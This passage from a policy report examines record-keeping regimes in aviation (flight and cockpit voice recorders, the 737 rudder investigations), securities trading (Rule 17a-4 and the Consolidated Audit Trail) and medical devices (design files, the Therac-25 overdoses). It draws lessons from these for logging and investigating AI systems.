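| US, 1987 to 1988 | Digital recorders, and more parameters for older types | After prominent accidents in the early 1980s |
| US, 1997 | At least 18 parameters on existing airliners, rising to 88 on new ones | After the 737 rudder accidents |
| US, 2008 | Two hours of cockpit voice | After Swissair 111 and other accidents |
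| International standard, 2016 | 25 hours of cockpit voice on large new aircraft from 2021 | Before the Alaska Airlines accident |
| US, 2024 to 2026 | 25 hours of cockpit voice | After Alaska Airlines and many earlier losses of audio |

Most of these steps came after people had died, but the delay had more than one cause. In the 1940s lawmakers acted before the technology was good enough. Suitable technology existed by the 1970s. According to Grossi, for 30 years after the 1957 rule, accident investigators kept asking for better recorders and the FAA repeatedly cited cost as its main reason for refusing.

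The 1972 flight recorder rule shows how an exemption for existing products can outlive its purpose. The rule applied only to aircraft types that the FAA first certified after September 1969. The Boeing 737 was certified earlier, so an airline could take delivery of a new 737 in 1985 and equip it with a flight recorder that met the 1957 standard.

### The missing rudder position

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, was approaching Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right and dived into the ground in about ten seconds, killing all 25 people on board. On 8 September 1994, another 737, USAir flight 427, went out of control and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people.

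In both cases investigators came to suspect the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right. Pilots move it with pedals, through a hydraulic valve. NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), the final report on flight 427, describes how this valve, which had two sliding parts, one inside the other, could fail. If the outer part jammed and the inner part then moved too far, the rudder could swing opposite to the pilot's command, so pressing harder on the pedal to correct the turn would make it worse.

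Comparing the recorded positions of the pedals and the rudder would have tested this theory directly. A mismatch would have meant that the valve was at fault, and a match that a pilot had probably pressed the wrong pedal. But neither aircraft recorded either position. United's recorder had five parameters and USAir's had 13, two more than the law required. The wreckage couldn't settle the question, since the NTSB found that the valve could jam without leaving any obvious mark.

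Investigators had to reconstruct the rudder's movement from its effects. They ran computer simulations to find which rudder movements would reproduce the recorded changes in heading. They flew a test aircraft through another aircraft's wake, because flight 427 had crossed wake turbulence just before the upset. They analysed thumps and engine noise on the voice recording, and asked outside specialists to study the pilots' speech and breathing for signs of strain. The NTSB also examined hardware from dozens of aircraft.

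The NTSB's first report on the United crash, in 1992, gave the cause as undetermined. Its report on the USAir crash came out in March 1999, four and a half years after that crash and eight years after United's. The NTSB could conclude only that a valve jam had "most likely" reversed the rudder in both. Because of the gap in the data, the cause could still be disputed. Boeing said in its submission, quoted in AVweb's *USAir 427*, that the recorder information was inadequate to prove what had happened. As late as May 1998, the FAA maintained that neither service experience nor testing had shown that a reversal had ever occurred.

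Investigators had a strong clue before the second crash. In July 1992 a United captain found a rudder pedal stopping short during a ground check, and tests showed that the valve from that aircraft could reverse. From March 1994 the FAA required repeated valve tests and eventual replacement. Better recorders therefore might not have prevented the crash of flight 427. But they could have shown in 1991 that this fault had already killed people, a powerful reason to replace the valves faster.

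A third aircraft, an ATR-72, rolled without command and crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, on 31 October 1994, less than eight weeks after the USAir accident. Its recorder stored about 115 parameters. The NTSB narrowed its inquiry to the wing control surfaces early on and issued urgent safety recommendations within days. The recorder must explain much of the difference in speed between the two investigations, but not all of it, because the accidents also differed in other ways.

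In February 1995 the NTSB urged the FAA to have all US airlines' 737s record the pilots' control inputs and the positions of the control surfaces by the end of that year. The FAA agreed with the aim but said the schedule would ground aircraft and cost too much. NTSB staff watched an installation and found that the industry had based its estimates on the assumption that mechanics would have to remove the rear lavatories to run the wires. Mechanics could use an existing access port instead, which would save 150 hours of labour.

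In June 1996, before the upgrade was required, the rudder of an Eastwind Airlines 737 moved against the captain's command near Richmond, Virginia. This time the aircraft landed safely and the crew could describe what had happened, but the recorder again lacked the rudder and pedal positions. The FAA issued its rule in July 1997. Existing airliners had until August 2001 to record at least 18 parameters, including rudder and pedal positions. New aircraft had to record 88 from August 2002. Southwest Airlines had started upgrading its older 737s a year before the rule, which suggests the work was practical. Metrojet had a 737 due for heavy maintenance in March 1999 but planned to leave the recorder upgrade until 2001.

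The NTSB still thought the list was too short. It wanted 737s to record how hard pilots pushed the rudder pedals, because the rudder linkage could flex enough for the pedals to return to neutral while the rudder stayed fully deflected. It also wanted them to record commands from the yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections. The 1997 rule required neither measurement on existing aircraft. Investigators knew to ask for them only because they had spent years studying this failure.

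### The erased cockpit recording

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a nearly new Boeing 737-9, as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. A violent crash cuts the power and stops the voice recorder, but a plane that lands safely may still have power at the gate. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2024), said that nobody had pulled the circuit breaker. The recorder kept running until it had recorded over all two hours of its sound.

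Investigators could determine why the panel came off without the lost cockpit recording. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the bolts that held the panel and had not put them back, and Boeing could not produce a record of the removal. But the crew's conversation after the sudden drop in cabin pressure would have been the best evidence of how well they could communicate and which procedures helped them.

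The NTSB had been warning about such losses for years. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet lined up to land on a taxiway in San Francisco where other airliners were waiting, and descended to 100 feet before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the audio. In 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour recorders on new aircraft, and replacements on existing ones by 1 January 2024 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2018). The Alaska accident happened four days after that date. European rules already required 25-hour recorders on newly built aircraft the size of the Alaska jet.

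By then the NTSB had listed 14 events from 2003 to 2018 in which the recorder had overwritten the audio, and at least 14 more since then. A longer loop would not save every such recording, because the recorder runs whenever the aircraft has power and a busy airliner can use up 25 hours in two or three days. Investigators learned of the San Francisco event after 46 hours, and of a 2013 event at Austin, Texas, after four days. In its final report on the Alaska accident, the NTSB (2025) therefore also called for better airline procedures to preserve the audio.

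Congress acted in May 2024, and the FAA completed its own rule in February 2026. A notice from August 2026, FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, gives the current position:

- Airliners built since 16 May 2025 must already have a 25-hour recorder.
- Existing airliners have until 16 May 2030. This deadline comes directly from the statute and needs no further FAA rule.
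- Larger aircraft with fewer than 30 seats need one if manufacturers build them on or after 2 February 2027.
- Lighter aircraft need one if built on or after 2 February 2029. Both of these groups include only aircraft that must carry a voice recorder anyway.

In December 2026, then, an airline can still legally fly an older airliner that keeps two hours of sound.

The FAA estimates that a 25-hour unit adds no more than $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft, or $69.7 million in total over 20 years. It could not estimate how many accidents the recordings would prevent, so it calculated that the rule's benefits would match its costs if it saved five lives in that time. Replacing the recorders in all 23,273 existing aircraft that carry one would cost about $582 million in equipment alone, so the FAA left existing aircraft out of its rule, though Congress had already required the replacement in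 airliners.

### The bargain behind the recordings

Pilots cannot switch off the cockpit microphone at will, and airlines pay for recorders whose data may later embarrass them. Several protections make this tolerable. The international protections are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the accident investigation standard maintained by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under Annex 13, the investigating authority must be independent, and its only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

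The NTSB has no power to fine an airline or write a safety rule. This weakness is also useful, because the NTSB has no rules of its own to defend. In the 737 case, it publicly classed the FAA's response on recorders as unacceptable and concluded that the delay had significantly hampered investigators. It is hard to imagine the FAA reaching that conclusion about itself. OpenAI, by contrast, set the scope of the outside review after the Hugging Face attack, and that scope did not include OpenAI's safeguards.

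An inquiry that avoids blame can still name a cause, and injured people can still sue. US law separates the inquiry from the lawsuits by barring the NTSB's conclusions from evidence in damages suits, but lawsuits can help the investigators. The NTSB's 1999 report discusses engineering orders from 1966 in which Parker, the valve's manufacturer, had changed dimensions to prevent "reverse flow". Parker found these orders while responding to requests from litigation over the USAir crash, and wrote to the NTSB about them six days before the report was adopted. Parker said the phrase referred to internal leakage and was unrelated to a rudder reversal.

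Other rules limit who can hear cockpit voice recordings and how they can be used. US law forbids the NTSB to release the audio to the public, although it can publish the relevant parts of the transcript. Courts can order access for a lawsuit only under restrictions. The FAA may use the recordings to investigate accidents, but its *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1987) has barred it from using them to fine pilots or take away their licences. Annex 13 discourages any use outside the investigation, but lets a country's designated authority allow it if the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future investigations.

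Pilots doubt that these limits are enough. Thirty-seven of the 114 comments on the 25-hour proposal raised privacy. Pilots' unions feared leaks and discipline, and some commenters predicted that crews who worried about being misunderstood would speak less openly, which could cause accidents. One union, the Independent Pilots Association, said that other countries were using recordings in criminal cases despite Annex 13. Several pilots objected that a 25-hour recording would also expose earlier flights that had nothing to do with the accident. They have a point, because the old 30-minute loop protected privacy by recording over almost everything.

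The FAA replied that its restrictions apply to recordings of any length and that nobody had reported it misusing one. It estimates that it receives recorder information in only about 75 investigations a year, so nobody at the agency will hear the vast majority of cockpit conversations. But it conceded that it has no control over a recording once the device is back with the airline that owns it, and told pilots to raise that concern with their employers. This hardly helps pilots whose main fear is their employer. However, the commenters did not offer strong evidence that longer recordings would make crews talk less, and the FAA decided that the value to investigators outweighed the risk.

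Recorders are little help with the many near misses that nobody investigates, so aviation relies on people to report them. In December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early on the way into Dulles airport and hit a Virginia ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

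The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, has run it since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in confidential reports, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, provided the act was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

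This removes much of the disincentive to candour that OpenAI and Anthropic faced when they disclosed their own incidents. However, it is easier to keep one pilot among many thousands anonymous than one of a few frontier developers. The reports are also limited as evidence. During the 737 inquiry, the NTSB consulted reports of sudden upsets, but because reporting is voluntary, nobody can calculate from the database how often such events happen. And once NASA has removed the names, investigators can't go back to the crew with questions.

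## Audit trails in securities trading

US securities firms must keep most of their records for years, even if nobody complains, and regulators can ask to see them at any time. The law also requires a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which links the orders that pass between firms. Regulators proposed the CAT three weeks after a market crash in 2010, and it took them 14 years to get it fully working.

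### Each firm's own books

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has had a rule on preserving records since 1948. Rule 17a-4 applies mainly to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The text in force in July 2026, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets several retention periods:

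- six years for the daily record of purchases and sales and for the main ledgers;
- three years for order tickets and for all communications about the firm's business, including internal memos;
- three years after the firm stops using it for each compliance manual, including every revision;
- the life of the firm for its charter and minute books.

A similar rule on manuals would have helped in the misdirected rent payment case, where the app company overwrote its old system prompts. Rule 17a-4 also requires a firm to keep its reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months, but the firm may regenerate them on request instead of storing them. If it has changed the software in the meantime, it must explain each change that affected the result.

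Many brokers store their records with an outside company. That company must acknowledge to the SEC that the records belong to the broker, and the broker remains responsible for them whatever the contract says. AI developers and their business customers have no such rule, and they can agree to zero data retention, under which the developer keeps nothing.

The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) describes the books brokers must keep as mostly standard ones that any prudent business would keep, so the requirement adds less to their costs than it might seem. A broker needs its record of trades to settle its customers' accounts. An AI company can run its business without last year's transcripts, so a similar duty would probably add more to its costs.

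From 1997 the SEC required firms that kept electronic records to put them on storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, such as a recordable CD. But as Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) explains, many brokers worked in systems they updated constantly, so they had to keep a separate copy just to comply. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative, with a compliance date of 3 May 2023. A firm may now use an ordinary editable system if it logs every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and can re-create the original record.

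The audit-trail alternative covers only the final version of a required record. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives the example of the daily list of trades, where the firm must track changes to the finished list but not each update made during the day. This makes sense for a list of trades but would be a poor model for AI agents, because investigators often find the error in the intermediate steps.

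### The crash of 6 May 2010

Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chair, told the Senate that the Dow Jones share index was down about 1.5% at 2 p.m. on 6 May 2010. Less than an hour later, the market plunged more than 5% within minutes, then quickly recovered. Some shares briefly sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date). In *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, their staffs described rebuilding even a few hours of trading as an enormous undertaking. According to Compliance Week, they found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, but could offer only working hypotheses about the cause.

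The final report came out on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. It traced the fall to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the trader's algorithm, which sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As other traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster.

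The records that regulators had in 2010 explain much of the delay. Regulators relied mainly on requests to individual brokers, called "blue sheets" after the colour of the original paper forms. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) notes that blue sheets cover only completed trades. They leave out changed or cancelled orders and the route an order took between firms. Other audit trails did record orders, but each covered only part of the market. To combine them, staff had to convert the data to a common format and match records that sometimes shared no identifying field.

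Better data would not have removed all the delay, because explaining a crash is harder than listing its trades. In 2015 US authorities accused another futures trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading others about demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Economists still dispute whether his orders mattered. In June 2010, before the final report, the SEC approved automatic pauses in trading for individual shares whose prices moved too far too fast. The pauses could limit the damage from another crash even if regulators did not know what had caused the first.

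### From proposal to full operation

On 26 May 2010, the SEC proposed Rule 613, which would require the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single audit trail covering every order. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) said the trail would help the agency reconstruct market events and detect manipulation, and that speed could matter when it tried to freeze the profits of illegal trading.

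The proposal asked firms to report in real time. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* calculated that live monitoring on 6 May would have given more than a minute's warning of the worst of the crash in some shares. FINRA replied that the SEC had greatly overvalued real-time reporting, and that corrected and validated data are more reliable. When the SEC adopted the rule in July 2012, it gave firms until 8 a.m. the next trading day to report. The CAT therefore helps investigators after an event but cannot stop a crash in progress.

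The exchanges then had to agree on a plan, which the SEC approved in November 2016. They replaced their first contractor with FINRA in 2019, and brokers began reporting in phases in 2020. In July 2024 the exchanges told the SEC that the system was complete.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) still excludes futures, covering only shares and share options, because the SEC could write a rule only for the markets it regulates. If the crash of 2010 happened again, the CAT would contain the fall in share prices, but investigators would need the CFTC's separate records to find the futures sell order that the official report blamed. Lawmakers could easily leave a similar gap in AI records by covering the model developer and omitting the company that runs the agent, or the reverse.

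### One order, from entry to execution

Suppose a customer uses an app to order 1,000 shares at up to $20 each. Her broker, A, passes the order to a larger firm, B, which sends it to an exchange. Each firm must report its own part, and when the order passes from one firm to another, both must report the number attached to it.

| Time | Event | Who reports it | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
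| 10:00:00.000 | A receives the order | A | A's order number, customer's account code |
| 10:00:00.020 | A sends it to B | A | A's order number, routing number R1 |
| 10:00:00.025 | B accepts it | B | R1, B's order number |
| 10:00:00.040 | B sends it to the exchange | B | B's order number, routing number R2 |
| 10:00:00.041 | The exchange accepts it | Exchange | R2, exchange's order number |
| 10:00:00.300 | The exchange matches 600 shares with a seller | Exchange | Exchange's numbers for both orders |
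| 10:00:07.000 | The customer cancels the other 400 shares | A, B and the exchange | Each firm's order number |

The central system links A's report to B's because both contain R1, and B's report to the exchange's because both contain R2. It then gives the whole chain one identifier. The trade of 600 shares also links to the seller's order, which has its own chain. If B left R1 out of its report, the chain would break between A and B, even if B recorded everything else.

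In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had no equivalent of the routing number R1. Their security teams matched their records by finding stolen credentials and a server name that happened to appear in both. Securities trading rules require firms to include a routing number so that their records can be linked.

The identifiers also compensate for inaccurate clocks. Brokers must keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, or within one second for events entered by hand. If B's clock ran 30 milliseconds slow, its records would show it accepting the order before the customer had placed it. Investigators could still work out the true sequence from R1. But no shared number links the orders of unrelated customers, and two brokers' clocks can legally differ by a tenth of a second. An automated trader can place and cancel many orders in that time, so investigators cannot always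 tell who acted first.

Another code links a customer's orders across all her brokers. With the CAT, a regulator can start from a suspicious pattern and search the whole market for the accounts behind it, whereas with blue sheets it had to know which brokers to ask.

### How regulators have used the trail

According to the SEC, investigators use records of orders and cancellations to look for spoofing and for layering, a related tactic in which a trader places false orders at several prices. They cannot detect either tactic from records of completed trades, because the trader cancels the false orders before anyone fills them.

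The SEC has also credited the CAT in specific cases. In December 2022 it charged an employee of a large asset manager and a retired trader with a scheme worth about $47 million. The employee allegedly told the trader about his firm's upcoming large orders so that the trader could buy or sell first. The SEC said its staff used CAT data to uncover the trading. Blue sheets would also have included these completed trades, but only after someone suspected the trader and asked his broker for the records.

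SEC staff also used the trail, then still incomplete, to study the surge in GameStop shares in January 2021. They used it to count the accounts trading the shares each day, a number that peaked at nearly 900,000. Their report came out in October, almost nine months later. A linked record therefore doesn't guarantee a quick answer, although it would be unfair to compare the report's timing with that of the 2010 inquiry, because the report covered weeks of trading and wider questions.

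These examples come from the SEC, which wanted the system. They are good evidence that the CAT is useful, but they cannot show how many cases the agency would have missed without it or whether the benefits justify the cost.

### Costs, personal data and who pays

In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. SEC chair Paul Atkins said, "The costs of operating the CAT have ballooned beyond belief" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

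Much of the increase in costs came from trading volume. The approved plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024, so records rose more than tenfold while costs rose more than fourfold. Much of the growth was in options quotes, whose median daily number rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Lawmakers who required activity logs for AI agents would have to expect similar errors in their estimates, since nobody can say how many actions agents will take in ten years.

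In September 2025 the SEC relaxed some requirements to save money. The exchanges' budget for 2026 was about $156 million, 37% below the first budget for 2025 but still nearly three times the original estimate. These figures cover only the central system, not what brokers spend on preparing and sending reports.

The plan approved in 2016 would also have put the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of ordinary investors in one database. Critics feared both hackers and government surveillance. The American Securities Association, a trade group and the system's most persistent opponent, called it a "honeypot" of sensitive information. The SEC gave way in stages:

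- In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers.
- In February 2025 it dropped the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals.
- In January 2026 it made both changes permanent, extended them to foreign individuals and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the customer details they already held.

Investigators can still use the code that links a customer's orders to follow one person's trading across the market, but they must ask a broker for the name. This slows them somewhat and removes the data a thief would most want. AI developers could likewise keep a pseudonymous code in the activity log and the customer's identity in a separate system. Unlike share orders, though, conversations often contain details that identify people.

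Randall (2026) reported in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* that a leak of case files at the SEC in the summer of 2026 gave the association a new argument for removing retail investors' identifiers from the CAT. Investors in Texas have brought a class action against the CAT, and in February 2026 the court extended a pause in that case until July. One of the legal challenges disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

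Other lawsuits concern who pays for the audit trail. The SEC had approved a funding arrangement that let the exchanges pass their whole share of the cost on to brokers. The American Securities Association sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck the arrangement down. In September the exchanges proposed a new one. According to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Overhaul Costs for Trade Audit Trail* (2025), they would create no new fees to pass on their share. The SEC issued a new funding order on 16 March 2026, and eight days later the association sued again in the same court.

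Brokers blame the system's management as well as its funding. *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, attributes the cost overruns to insular decisions by the exchanges that run the system. Brokers have an interest in paying less, but a body that can pass on its costs has little reason to control them.

In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether to replace the CAT altogether. On 20 November it proposed to keep the trail but repeal Rule 613. Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC, which would own the system and pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the draft would also put clock standards into a federal rule and require firms to keep their clock-checking logs for three years. Nasdaq, FINRA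 and the large trading firm Citadel were among the earlier supporters of public funding. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and Rule 613 remains in force. Public funding would end the dispute over fees, but Congress could then weaken the trail by cutting its budget, without repealing any duty.

### Penalties for missing records

Rule 17a-4 covers text messages about a firm's business as well as letters. But for years, bankers discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones, where their employers kept no copies. In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC over these missing records. Its brokerage arm admitted that the practice was widespread and that managing directors and other senior supervisors took part. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms on a single day. By January 2025 its penalties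 in such cases totaled more than $2 billion, from more than 100 firms.

The SEC did not have to prove that any missing message concealed a fraud or cost an investor money, because failing to keep the message was itself the violation. The SEC would usually need a lost message to prove that it had done harm, so a rule that required such proof would favour the firms that lost the most messages. In JPMorgan's case the SEC also found that the gaps had affected its other investigations, because the firm had answered subpoenas without searching employees' phones.

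In September 2024 two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, criticized the campaign. They argued that even firms that made serious efforts could not achieve perfect compliance, and called for a different approach. The number of offenders gives their objection some force. More than 100 firms broke the rule, and they may all have been careless, or the rule may demand more control over employees' phones than an employer can have. The SEC itself lost almost a year of text messages in September 2023, when an automatic policy led its technology staff to wipe the phone of Gary Gensler, its chair during most of the campaign.

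Without proof of harm, a regulator also has little basis for setting the size of a penalty. The SEC gave considerable weight to how firms behaved after finding the problem. Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, paid no penalty in 2024 after it reported itself, cooperated and fixed its procedures. A similar policy would partly offset the disadvantage AI developers face when they search their old transcripts and publish what they find.

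A separate law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, makes it a crime to knowingly destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. This applies even if the investigation has not begun, provided the person had one in mind. Congress passed the Act after the energy company Enron collapsed and staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents about the company. The Act also makes it a crime for accountants to knowingly and wilfully fail to keep the papers from their audits of public companies. It requires them to keep the papers for five years, and the SEC's rules extend this to seven.

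The obstruction offence applies far beyond finance, and an AI developer that deleted transcripts to frustrate a federal inquiry could already be committing it. But the law does not require anyone to make records, and a developer that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, with no inquiry in mind, does not break it. Prosecutors must also prove intent, which is difficult when a company can point to an ordinary deletion policy. Andersen's staff shredded Enron papers under such a policy. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 under an older obstruction law, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. Under a rule like 17a-4, a regulator would need to show only that the firm had a duty to keep the papers and no longer had them.

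## Design files, approval and injury reports for medical devices

Flight recorders and trading records document a system in use. Medical device law also requires the maker to produce evidence before the first sale and to keep a record of the design in case the device later injures someone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces these duties. Congress and the FDA added many of them only after devices had hurt patients. The evidence needed before sale still varies greatly from one device to another.

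### Two routes to market

Since 1976 the FDA has sorted devices into three classes by risk. Companies can sell most Class I devices, such as bandages and tongue depressors, without FDA review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs and many infusion pumps. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do the most damage if they failed, such as replacement heart valves.

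A class III device normally needs premarket approval. The maker must give the FDA scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that offers reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Most class II devices need only clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. A maker whose moderate-risk device has no older equivalent can use the De Novo route.

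Clearance makes sense for a slightly different syringe, which hardly needs its own clinical trial. But clearance relies on a comparison with an older device, so it can be no more reliable than the evidence on that device. A change that looks small may also remove the part that kept the older device safe.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

The FDA let the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), onto the US market by the clearance route. AECL's previous model had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that blocked the beam if something was out of place. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for much of this protection.

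Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25 machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and three of them died from the overdose or its complications. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the output. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, nothing reduced it to a safe level.

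On 21 March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and its software could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code that the manual didn't explain, along with a dose far below the prescription. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient, who died five months after the accident, had been prescribed 180 rads. Simulations later estimated that he received 16,500 to 25,000.

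AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the clinic began treating patients again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. This time the operator remembered exactly what she had typed. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated the steps until they reproduced the error, which appeared only when someone edited as fast as a practised operator. The next day an AECL engineer could not produce it until Hager explained how fast he had to type.

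A log of keystrokes with their times would have given AECL that sequence after the first Tyler accident, three weeks before the second. If the log had also included the turntable position and beam settings, it would have shown that they didn't match. But a record of the dose alone could have misled everyone. The radiation had overloaded the machine's sensors, so they registered too little of it, and an accurate printout of their readings would have shown an underdose.

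Investigators of the other accidents had even less evidence. In the first accident, in Marietta, Georgia, the printout feature was off. At Yakima, Washington, a patient developed striped burns that might have matched the slots in a metal tray, but the hospital had thrown the trays away before anyone thought the burns abnormal. Leveson and Turner explain that without a record of the machine's internal state, investigators cannot tell whether a sensor, the software or a moving part failed. Nobody can now determine which software errors, if any, caused three of the six accidents. When users asked for a printed audit trail in 1987, AECL replied that the machine did not have enough memory.

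After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL wrongly blamed a small switch, although it couldn't make the switch fail. It modified the machines and told hospitals that this had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". Yakima's physicist later cited that claim as one reason the staff had not suspected the machine. AECL also told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, and Hager said it told him that it knew of no overdoses. Each hospital was therefore investigating what looked like an isolated event.

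In January 1987, after the cause at Tyler had been found, a different software error led to another overdose at Yakima. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this overdose too, but nine months after Tyler AECL had not yet installed them. In February the FDA and the Canadian authorities told AECL to advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine.

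### The design file

AECL's development records were as sparse as its operating records. One programmer had written the software over several years, with very little documentation, and he left the company in 1986. When the FDA asked for a test plan, AECL replied that no single plan or report existed. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL had excluded programming errors, yet it estimated the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

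Other makers also had trouble with design. The FDA attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls from October 1983 to September 1989 to design faults (*Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation*, 1996). For software the figure was over 90%, generally because the maker had not validated it before routine production. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 gave the FDA power over the design process. The FDA finished its rule in October 1996 and began full enforcement of the design requirements in June 1998, more than a decade after the last Therac-25 accident.

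The 1996 rule required a design history file, in which the maker records what the device must do, the design meant to do it, the reviews at each stage, the tests of the design against its requirements, and later changes. For the Therac-25, one requirement might have been that the beam must never fire unless the turntable matched the chosen mode. An engineer would have had to write a test for it and keep the result. The test might still have missed a fault that depended on typing speed, but an investigator could have seen what AECL had tested.

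On 2 February 2026 the FDA replaced the 1996 rule with one based on ISO 13485, an international quality standard. The design history file became the "design and development file". FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) describes the old and new record-keeping requirements as substantively similar, and the duty still covers all class II and III devices and a few in class I. Lawmakers writing a similar duty for AI could borrow several of its details:

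- Makers need not record every idea from the earliest stage of design. They must document changes once they have approved the initial requirements.
- The duty starts before sale. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* confirms that it also covers experimental devices in clinical trials.
- Inspectors may now read a company's internal audits, audits of its suppliers and management reviews, which the old rule shielded. The FDA says this adds no burden because makers already show them to other regulators (FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*).
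- The old rule required each design review to include someone without direct responsibility for that stage. The new one does not say so explicitly, which the FDA defends as flexibility.

The early start matters most for AI, because a duty that began at release might have missed all the 2026 incidents described above. Access to internal audits is harder to judge. It would let a regulator find out whether a company had ignored its own warnings, but staff may write less candid audits if they expect an inspector to read them.

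The standard bases the retention period on the device's expected lifetime, with a minimum of two years, whereas the EU AI Act sets a fixed period of ten years for technical files. A lifetime is easier to define for an artificial hip than for an AI model that customers have built into other products.

### From an injury back to the device

A design file is of little use in investigating an injury unless the device involved can be matched to it. Most devices therefore carry a unique device identifier, which RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* describes as a numeric or alphanumeric code for tracing a device through distribution and use. One part identifies the maker and model, and the other can give the batch, serial number or expiry date. For software sold as a download, the code must include the version number. AI developers could similarly record the exact model version in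 every log entry. However, device makers don't have to assign these codes before commercial distribution, and a similar exemption for AI would leave out unreleased models.

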